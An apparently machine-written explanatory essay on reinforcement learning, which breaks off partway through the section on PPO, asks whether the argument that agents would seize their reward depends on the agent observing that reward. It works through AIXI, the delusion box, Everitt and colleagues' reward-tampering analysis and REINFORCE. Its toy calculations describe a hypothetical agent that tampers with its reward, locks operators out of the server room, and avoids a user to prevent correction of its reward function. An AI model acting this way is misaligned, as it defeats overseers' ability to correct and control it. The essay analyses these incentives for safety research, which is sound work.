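# Reward the agent observes and reward used only in training: which one the reward-seizure argument needs

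## The reinforcement learning loop and the claim that agents would seize their reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers use it to train programs that play board games, control robots or answer questions in chat. Some researchers have long worried that a capable enough program trained this way would abandon its task and take control of the machinery that assigns the score. Whether it would depends partly on where the score goes, which most descriptions of the field leave vague. In some designs the program receives the score as an input while it acts, but in most modern ones only a separate piece of software receives the score, which it uses to adjust the program.

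### The loop

Theorists divide the world into an agent and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $S_t$, and the agent receives an observation $O_t$, which may show only part of that state. The agent then picks an action $A_t$. The environment moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and a reward $R_{t+1}$ follows, a single number that scores the step.

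A rule called the reward function determines the reward at each step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so three diamonds and one rock give a reward of 2.

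An episode is one bounded run of the agent, such as a single game, after which everything starts afresh. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step to the last step $T$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Many formulations also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^{k-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 0.39 times as much as the same reward on the next step. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. The standard objective is to maximize expected return, which is why a good chess program will give up a queen to win the game.

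The agent contains a policy and a training algorithm. The policy is the function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Today it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The training algorithm is the program that uses reward to change those weights, and it never picks an action. It may run after every step, or a week later on another computer.

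### One button, two machines

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate how learning systems can go wrong. Suppose a supervisor presses a button whenever the robot has properly cleaned a spot. The reward is 1 for a step with a press and 0 for a step without one. An episode is one evening's shift, and its return is the number of presses. Anyone watching would say that the robot "gets a reward" at each press, whether the robot observes the reward or the reward is used only to train it.

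In one machine, the button sends a radio signal to the robot, and at the next step the policy's input contains both the camera image and the number 1. This number is observed reward, and the policy can respond to it immediately. For example, without any change to its weights, a suitably trained robot could learn in a single evening that its supervisor cares more about windows than floors, and switch to the windows.

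In the other machine, which has training-only reward, the button writes to a log on a computer in the basement. The policy's input contains only the camera picture. After the shift, the training algorithm reads the log and changes the weights to make the actions that came before a press more likely in similar situations. If somebody cut the cable to the basement during the shift, the robot would keep cleaning as before, and the cut would have no effect until the next round of training. By contrast, cutting the radio link in the first machine would change the policy's input at the next step.

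Agent theory usually assumes that the agent observes its reward, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. Training a network with policy gradients, a widespread family of algorithms, is closer to the case where reward is used only in training. An engineer can also let the agent observe the reward that trains it, and a policy may see a score that is only a copy of that reward. Amodei and colleagues discuss Atari games, where the screen displays the points, and imagine an agent that can alter the displayed score without altering the real one. Altering the display would not change the reward used to train the agent.

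### The reward-seizure argument

Suppose an agent chooses its actions to maximize its expected return. The supervisor presses the button only when she is satisfied, so cleaning earns a press now and then, while controlling the button would earn one at every step. An agent that can foresee this and can get to the button therefore prefers seizing it to cleaning. Once it has the button, the main threat to its return is losing control of it. The supervisor may take the button back, the power may fail, or somebody may switch the robot off. The agent uses whatever resources it can gather to make these events less likely, and because no protection is perfect, it always has a use for more.

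An example with invented numbers shows how the first step works. Suppose good cleaning earns one press every five steps, while capturing the button takes 20 steps, during which the robot earns nothing, and then yields one press per step. Over an episode of $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least 20, cleaning earns $N/5$ presses and capture earns $N - 20$. In 20 steps, cleaning earns 4 presses and capture earns none. The two plans break even at 25 steps, and over 1,000 steps capture earns 980 presses to cleaning's 200. The calculation doesn't assume that the robot bears the supervisor any malice or misunderstands what she wants.

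Amodei and colleagues give the physical reason for taking this seriously. A reward, even one as abstract as the score in a board game, needs a sensor or a set of transistors to compute it, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could interfere with that device. Where a human being is part of the device, they add, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Everitt and colleagues put the incentive more formally. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn raises the agent's observed reward. Capturing the button meets both conditions, at least in the machine with the radio link. (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne have since set out the assumptions behind a full version of the argument.)

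Everitt and colleagues define observed reward as the output of the process that computes reward, which the agent receives as input. They model agents that learn while deployed in the same environment where reward is computed. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that gather data in one phase and learn in another, but they leave the details to later work. They also set aside the case in which training produces a network with an aim of its own. Their analysis precisely describes the incentive that a reward maximizer faces, but it does not establish whether training produces one.

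### Tampering with the score and gaming it

Everitt and colleagues use the name "reward process" for the whole chain that produces the reward. In the office, it consists of the supervisor's eyes and judgement, the button, and the wire or radio link behind it. Reward tampering, or wireheading, means raising the reward by interfering with this chain instead of doing the task. An agent can interfere with the reward function itself or with the information that reaches it. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to give itself any score. In a biological case, James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats able to stimulate their own brains through an electrode became so attached to the button that they forgot to eat and sleep.

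In specification gaming, the agent leaves the reward process intact and earns its reward through a solution the designer did not intend. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a designer who notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards a robot for using it. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. In another of their examples, a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may start making messes. In both cases the sensors work and the reward function computes what its programmer wrote, but the designer chose the wrong thing to measure.

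The border between tampering and other ways of getting unintended reward is not perfectly sharp. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may close its eyes. Since the camera supplies information to the reward function, that looks like tampering on Everitt and colleagues' definition. If the robot instead throws an opaque sheet over the mess, the camera works perfectly but still gives the reward function misleading information. Amodei and colleagues call all of these cases "reward hacking", and Everitt and colleagues describe "specification gaming" as a broad label for unintended reward from any cause. The narrow sense of "tampering" is still worth keeping here.

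Gaming a reward function and replacing it have different remedies. A better reward function can fix gaming, at least in principle, but it does nothing against an agent that replaces the function. Amodei and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace it. Gaming also requires no knowledge of reward. Suppose the basement machine scores the robot by how much bleach it uses. The training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior came before a high score, so the robot pours more bleach each week, even though its policy has only ever received camera pictures. Amodei and colleagues reported in 2016 that learning agents had exploited glitches to win video games. Such cases show that training finds loopholes, but they are weak evidence that the resulting policy seeks reward, since a policy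 with no notion of reward could have learned the same trick.

### How the textbook picture hides the difference

The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, draws the loop as two boxes, with an arrow for the action running from agent to environment and arrows for the state and the reward running back. It says the agent's goal is to maximize "a numerical reward signal". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a passage from the textbook that describes the agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". The box marked "agent" contains the training algorithm as well as the policy, so the reward arrow fits the basement cable just as well as the radio link, which a newcomer will naturally picture.

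Sutton and Barto's book includes both reward the agent observes and reward used only in training. When they sketch an agent that sees only part of its environment, they treat the reward as a known function of the observation, perhaps one component of it. When they describe actor–critic methods, the component that picks the actions (the actor) has no direct access to reward. A second component, the critic, turns the reward into an error signal that adjusts the actor. They also call reward the main basis for altering the policy, which is what reward does when it is used only in training, and nearby they make it the agent's sole objective. The difference matters little for the book's purposes, which are mainly to explain how learning algorithms work.

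Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore lie outside the agent, and so does the computation of its reward, even if that runs on a chip in the robot's own chest. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, but the agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed. Sutton and Barto have good reason for this rule, because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its reward at will would have no task left.

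The rule that the environment is whatever the agent cannot set at will does not protect the supervisor's button. It places the button outside the agent, but the agent's actions affect the environment, and the button may well be within reach of its arm. An agent that cannot set the button at will may still be able to capture it in twenty steps, and the reward-seizure argument depends on that possibility.

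Abel and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no standard model of an agent, which helps to explain why the ambiguity has lasted. The environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Researchers can therefore specify exactly what reward an environment gives without specifying which part of the agent receives it. Abel and colleagues also examine the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of "a received scalar signal". They report a result by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a reward function of the usual kind can express a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom is that any two outcomes can be compared, which some philosophers deny for values such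 as happiness and justice. The result concerns what a designer can express as a reward and does not settle what a network will pursue after training on that reward.

Philosophers who apply reinforcement learning to people and animals have run into the same double role. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a set of slides for a symposium talk, calls it the puzzle of reward. Whatever serves as reward in us should supply update signals simple enough to match innate responses to food or injury, and it should also be what we are ultimately trying to get. Standard theory assumes that one number does both. In his example, a mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese worth a reward of 1. If the mouse expected nothing, the prediction error is 1, and the value it attaches to the sound goes up. Reward plays its updating role here whether or not the mouse has any interest in the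 signal itself.

If the reward signal is the goal, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it. De Font-Reaulx objects that people regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, which the mind estimates and tries to maximize, so a manufactured signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. The proposal is philosophical, and the slides include no experiment of his own. But it shows that an agent can receive a reward signal, learn from it and still have no reason to seize its source, so even the radio link may not be enough for the reward-seizure argument.

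The office robot therefore leaves two questions open. The first is whether the reward-seizure argument needs a policy that receives its reward, or also applies to one that sees only camera images of the room while its rewards are logged in the basement. The second is what the camera-only policy would try to seize if training could make it pursue reward.

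## Reward as part of what the agent observes

Theorists usually describe the office robot with the radio link as a history-based agent. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For the robot, the observation is a camera image and the reward is the 1 or 0 from the button. The history is the full record $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$. A policy maps this record to the next action, and an environment maps the record and that action to probabilities for the next percept.

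The next percept may depend on the entire history, unlike the next state in a Markov decision process. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent meant to succeed in a vast range of environments cannot rely on simplifying assumptions like the Markov property. The history includes past rewards as well as past images, and the policy can use both.

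### AIXI in one line

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

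Here $k$ is the current step and $m$ is the last step of the agent's lifetime. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Given $q$ and the agent's actions, $U$ outputs a string of observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has received so far, together with whichever future the agent is considering. A program that predicts a reward of 0 at a step where the agent received 1 is permanently excluded. AIXI does all its learning this way, without weights or a separate training algorithm.

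Each program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A program one bit longer than another counts half as much, and one ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Simple explanations of the history therefore dominate the agent's predictions.

The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life at step $m$. To its left, maximums alternate with sums because at each step up to $m$ the agent picks its best action, then averages over the percepts that might follow. A chess program searches similarly, but it assumes its opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, whereas AIXI weights every reply by its plausibility. The agent performs the first action of the best plan, receives a percept and calculates again.

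No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of universal intelligence, and notes that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. The measure is the expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Rough approximations can run, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. AIXI is useful for the reward-seizure argument because it only maximizes expected return.

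Reward appears in the formula twice. In the last sum, the rewards already received are evidence about which programs could be the environment. In the bracket, future rewards are what the agent maximizes.

The bracket does not show where a reward came from. Suppose one of the programs simulates the office accurately. In one simulated future the robot cleans a spot and the supervisor presses the button, and in another the robot presses the button itself. Both futures add a reward of 1 to the total. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a person who presses a button when she sees an apricot on a plate. An agent could produce the same signal with a fake apricot, by taking over the button, by changing how the button affects its percepts, or by controlling the reward channel directly. As long as the agent can do none of these things,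 maximizing reward means serving apricots.

The robot's experience does not settle whether it should count clean floors or button presses as the source of reward. If it has never touched the button, a program in which clean floors cause reward fits its history as well as one in which button presses do. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne use this ambiguity in a thought experiment with a camera and a box.

### A planner's calculation

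An invented example shows how an agent that maximizes observed reward behaves once it can tamper with that reward. The agent runs for ten steps and knows its situation exactly. Working gives a reward of 0.6 per step. Tampering takes one step, which gives no reward, and afterwards the agent receives 1 per step. But at the start of each later step, the operators permanently cut off the reward with probability 0.2. The agent can prevent this by spending one more step without reward on protection, such as locking the operators out of the server room.

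Working for all ten steps earns 6. If the agent tampers and leaves it at that, its reward survives to the second step with probability 0.8, to the third with probability 0.64, and so on:

$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^9 \approx 3.46$$

If the agent tampers in step 1 and builds its protection in step 2, the operators have only one chance to stop it. It avoids being stopped with probability 0.8 and then collects a reward of 1 per step for eight steps, so its expected return is $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$, the highest of the three plans.

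Over a horizon of $N$ steps, working earns $0.6N$ and protected tampering earns $0.8(N-2)$. The two are equal at $N = 8$, and tampering earns more over any longer horizon.

| Horizon | Work | Tamper, no protection | Tamper, then protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 3.0 | 2.36 | 2.4 |
| 8 steps | 4.8 | 3.16 | 4.8 |
| 10 steps | 6.0 | 3.46 | 6.4 |
| 100 steps | 60.0 | 4.00 | 78.4 |

Unprotected tampering has a lower expected return than honest work at every horizon, since that return can never exceed 4. Tampering does better than honest work only when the agent spends a step keeping the operators out. The agent keeps them out because this raises the expected sum of its future rewards, and it has no separate desire for security or control.

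The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the operators had more than a 25% chance of stopping the agent before its protection was ready, the ten-step agent would go back to work. Above 40%, it would work whatever its horizon. A reward of 0.65 a step for honest work would also make the ten-step agent work. Vigilant operators can therefore deter such a planner, unless it can easily make them less vigilant first. The calculation also assumes that the agent predicts its future rewards and compares plans by them. A network trained by gradient updates on the same rewards does not necessarily do this.

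In 2012, Hutter asked whether a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, rewarded through a combination of its battery level and a teacher's marks, would "take drugs", meaning hack its own reward system. He guessed that it probably would not, because it would soon die and its long-term reward would be small. That reasoning fits the unprotected column of the table, where the hack ends too early to be worth it, but it doesn't apply to a hack that the agent has secured. Hutter also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher among the open questions, and he called the whole subject essentially unexplored. Wyeth and Hutter are more pessimistic and write that AIXI's pursuit of return would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

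A reward maximizer's behavior also depends on its beliefs. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis that implements such agents in a web browser, describes an agent that begins nearly certain that the squares around it are traps. It receives a reward of −1 for each step it waits and would receive −5 per step forever in a trap, so it stays in its corner and never discovers that there are no traps. An agent nearly certain that the reward button was such a trap would leave the button alone.

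In another of Aslanides's demonstrations, an approximation of AIXI searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify itself so that every later percept carries the maximum reward. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally until the self-modification tile comes within that range, then heads straight for it and does nothing useful afterwards. As in the toy case, whether the agent tampers depends on how far ahead it plans. But Aslanides programmed the agent to maximize observed reward, so the demonstration is not evidence that training would produce this behavior.

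### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau ask which kinds of agent would tamper with their own inputs. They place an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change these observations in any way. At the start the box changes nothing. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to conclude that the box probably exists.

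They compare four agents that plan in the same general way as AIXI but count different things as success.

The reinforcement-learning agent adds up the rewards in its percepts, each between 0 and 1, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau also work out how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward per step it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would give full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71.

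The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. Its designer gives it a test, and it succeeds when its observations pass. Each step of delay halves the value of success. This agent also uses the box if it can fake the required observations faster than it can bring them about. If faking them takes three steps and bringing them about takes five, a probability of one quarter that the box exists is enough for the agent to use it.

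The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something perfectly predictable and stops looking at the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version will not use the box consistently.

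Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and only some of the arguments are proofs. Even so, the goal-seeking agent is important for the reward-seizure argument because it tampers even though it receives no reward. It measures its success by percepts and can forge the ones it needs. The knowledge-seeking agent also learns everything through its percepts, but forging them does not help it. Whether an agent has a reason to tamper therefore depends on what it counts as success, and a reward channel is only one way to give it a reason.

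Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their code. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which succeeds at each step if its original code is still in place. In a simple case they examine, the only alternative to the reinforcement-learning agent's code is a "simpleton" program that always sets its observed reward to 0. The agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, but gets nothing once its code is replaced. An optimal reward maximizer that knows its environment therefore behaves just like an agent built only to survive. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour, though they do not prove it. The protection step in the toy case has a similar explanation, since an agent that has secured the maximum reward can only gain by making it last.

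The reinforcement-learning agent can also watch for threats while it does this, because it needs to forge only the reward and can leave the rest of its observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to overwrite the observations that would warn them of danger.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would avoid the delusion box, but it would have no motive to do tasks such as cleaning offices, which is a serious drawback. Aslanides also found that two knowledge-seeking agents that look for surprising observations became stuck on a source of random noise and stopped exploring, while a version that values only information about the environment explored normally.

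### Inner reward and observed reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward a judge gives from the reward that reaches the agent. The judge looks at the state of the world $s$ and issues an inner reward $\check r$. The agent receives the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ describes what the agent's sensors do to the signal in that state. If the sensors work properly, $d_s$ leaves the number unchanged. If the agent has rewired them to report 1 whatever happens, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into 1.

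Their example is a chess player whose judge gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent would win 70% of its games by playing honestly and lose the rest, its expected reward from honest play is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If it instead forfeits the game to rewire the sensor, the inner reward, which the judge gives, is −1, but the observed reward is 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward therefore rewires the sensor, while one that maximizes inner reward plays chess.

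The two agents differ in one term of the formula by which they value an action $a$:

$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \Big[ \sum_{r} r\,P(r \mid s) \Big] \qquad\qquad \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

$P(s \mid a)$ is the agent's probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $P(r \mid s)$ is its probability of then observing reward $r$. The agent on the left, a reward maximizer, adds up observed rewards. The agent on the right, a utility agent, applies a function $u$ to the state of the world and does not use observed reward. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to the two sides in the debate about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant illusions. The reward maximizer would plug itself in, while the utility agent would decline.

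The utility agent's drawback is that a designer must write $u$, which can be done for chess but not easily for human happiness. The function must also work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which may be unreadable in a neural network. Reward is attractive because a supervisor can give it by pressing a button, without defining what she wants.

### Agents that see reward without maximizing it

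The history-based framework allows a compromise in which the agent observes reward but maximizes something else. In the AIXI formula, a designer could leave the rewards in the last sum, where they serve as evidence, and put another quantity in the bracket. Aslanides gives the general definition of an agent with a utility function over its whole history. The ordinary reinforcement learner is the special case in which that function returns the latest reward. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a broad class of such functions and prove that optimal policies exist for them.

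Replacing the reward sum with a utility function over histories does not by itself prevent tampering, because that function still depends on the agent's percepts. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, for example, can satisfy its utility function by altering its own observations instead of achieving the intended goal.

Everitt and Hutter try a different approach, in which the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and maximizes its best estimate of that function. This resembles de Font-Reaulx's proposal about people. The approach fails if the agent takes every reward at face value, because after rewiring its sensor to show 1, the agent will conclude that it has reached a state worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as the reward maximizer does. Treating reward as evidence protects an agent only if the agent also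 allows for the possibility that the evidence is forged.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's choices. The agent predicts both the reward it will observe in a state and the reward that the true utility function would assign there. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state to which the action could lead. They disagree if the agent rewires its sensor to report a 1. The agent is then certain that it will observe a 1, but if there are three possible rewards and it has no idea which positions are good, it assigns only a one-in-three chance to the true value being 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the agent's valuation depends only on states of the world and its beliefs about utility, not on the observed reward. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change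 anyone's belief about whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should.

The proof covers an agent that takes a single action, and it assumes that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. The designer must also give the agent starting beliefs about utility that match its predictions of reward whenever its sensors work correctly, and Everitt and Hutter don't settle how to do this robustly. Within those limits, they prove for an artificial agent what de Font-Reaulx suggests about people.

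### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives an agent has. These diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, the quantities it maximizes as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the item at the arrow's start when it decides.

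In these diagrams, a dotted arrow from a reward to a later decision means that the agent sees the reward, and a diamond around a reward means that the agent maximizes it. An agent can do either without the other. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest diagram, the agent sees the whole state and knows the reward function. The reward is in a diamond, but no dotted arrow leads from it because the agent could calculate the reward itself. When the agent does not know the reward function, they add dotted arrows from past rewards, which now carry information.

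An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a diamond. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot prove one, because the incentive may be absent even when such a path exists.

For an ordinary reward maximizer whose reward function is a program within its reach, there is a path from its action through the future reward function to its future reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove this path, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$, and let $k$ be the present step. The ordinary agent maximizes the sum on the left, and the modified agent maximizes the one on the right:

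$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The modified agent predicts the future states each plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. Suppose that tampering in the toy case means rewriting the function so that it always returns 1. The ordinary agent still expects 6.4 from tampering and protecting. The modified agent scores that plan 0, because its current function gives no reward for ten steps without work. It scores working at 6, so it chooses to work.

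This agent needs a reward function that it can apply to imagined states, though it does not need to observe reward. A supervisor with a button does not provide such a function, so the robot would first need a program that stood in for her judgement.

The change removes the incentive to swap the reward function for a more generous one, but it can create an incentive to defend the existing one. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds in which the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on special tiles. The ordinary agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that scores plans with its present function, and foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, avoids the user to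 prevent the correction and goes on collecting rocks.

Another version of the agent plans as though it would keep its present reward function and control all its later actions. This assumption is false, but it leads the agent to see nothing to gain or lose from a correction. The agent therefore doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if two conditions hold. The score given by the present function must not depend on future reward functions, and the function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition could fail if other agents could read the function and cooperated more readily with agents that had some functions than with agents that had others.

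### Tampering with the function's inputs

An agent that always uses its present reward function may still feed that function false information. Suppose the agent in the toy case leaves the function alone but feeds it a recording of perfect work, which the function scores at 1 per step. Tampering and protecting is then worth 6.4 again, even as scored by the present function, so the agent tampers. In the diagram, the path now runs from the action through the sensors to the reward.

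Everitt and colleagues give a gridworld example of this case too. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and it can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with these pictures and walking to the goal area. The agent shares the camera with the reward function and needs it to find its way, so it has some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent no longer has this reason to keep that camera's view clear.

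Everitt and colleagues adopt one remedy from Bill Hibbard, which is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to its latest observation. An agent that saw the grid before it covered the lens with pictures still has reason to track where the real diamonds are, because it will need to predict what it would see if the pictures came off. A reward function applied to those beliefs would not give reward for the pictures. For this to work, the agent must not gain by changing how it forms beliefs. Everitt and colleagues again ensure this by having it plan as though its current predictive model would stay in place. The reward function must also score the beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that are wrongly scored as success.

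## Reward as a number used only to update the network

AIXI uses its past rewards to choose every action. Language models, the networks behind chat assistants, usually never receive a reward as input during reinforcement learning, like the office robot whose button writes to a log in the basement. The policy is the language model itself, which takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An episode is usually one answer to one question.

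### One training step

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The correct answer is 77.

The training program feeds the question to the network, which gives a probability for every possible first token. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the answer is complete. The network's input is therefore the question and the tokens it has already produced. If the model can use a search engine, the results also become part of the input, but the training program leaves them out of the later update because the model did not write them, as *CriticSearch* (2025) describes. Since the draws are random, the same question can yield different answers. Suppose four attempts end in 77, 75, 58 and 77.

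A separate program, the grader, assigns rewards only after the network has finished writing. It extracts the final number from each answer, compares it with the correct answer, 77, and records rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For code, the grader runs unit tests, which check the code's output against known results. No program can check an explanation of an economic concept this way, so the grader for such answers is usually a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

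The training program next turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each answer did than expected. It then runs the answers through the network again and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the probability of each answer's tokens. It multiplies the result by that answer's advantage. The network's input in this second pass is still only the question and the answer, and the program applies the advantage outside the network.

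Finally, the program shifts the weights slightly to make the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. The altered network then receives the next question, and its input contains no record of the previous question or its scores. Lambert explains that in large systems, one group of processors often generates answers while another computes the updates and sends back new weights. The processors that generate the answers don't need the rewards.

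Some developers grade each step of the policy's reasoning as well as the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the company DeepSeek, describes a version where a reward model scores every step. The scoring still begins after the policy has produced the whole answer, so a low score for the second step cannot influence how the policy writes the third.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The update goes back to REINFORCE, a class of algorithms that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined for networks with random outputs. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ an answer and $R(x,y)$ the grader's reward. A network with weights $\theta$ produces $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so its expected reward is

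$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The training program needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises expected reward fastest. The reward for a given answer does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

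The second step uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. It turns a sum over all possible answers, which nobody could compute, into an average over answers the network actually produces, which the program can estimate from a handful of samples. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

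The terms to the right of the bar are the network's input when it produces token $t$, namely the question and the earlier tokens. A history-based agent's input would also include the earlier rewards. In REINFORCE, the reward appears only as a multiplier.

The program does not need information about how the grader works, because it never differentiates $R$. It needs one number for each answer, and it would use a number from a hacked server exactly as it uses one from a legitimate test. If the policy acts in a changing environment, the probabilities that govern the environment, like $R$, do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient.

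In Williams's networks, a unit produces its output from its input and its weights, and the reward arrives afterwards and changes only the weights. Williams writes that the reward is "broadcast to all units in the net", which sounds like observed reward, but he counts the learning rule as part of each unit. His "learner", like the agent in the textbook diagram, includes the training algorithm.

REINFORCE also allows the program to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

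$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A good baseline makes the estimate from a few samples much less noisy. The difference $R - b$ is the simplest form of advantage.

### What PPO and GRPO add

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of answers for one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which takes several updates from the same batch. After the first of these, the network is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the old ones, and maximizes the average of

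$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

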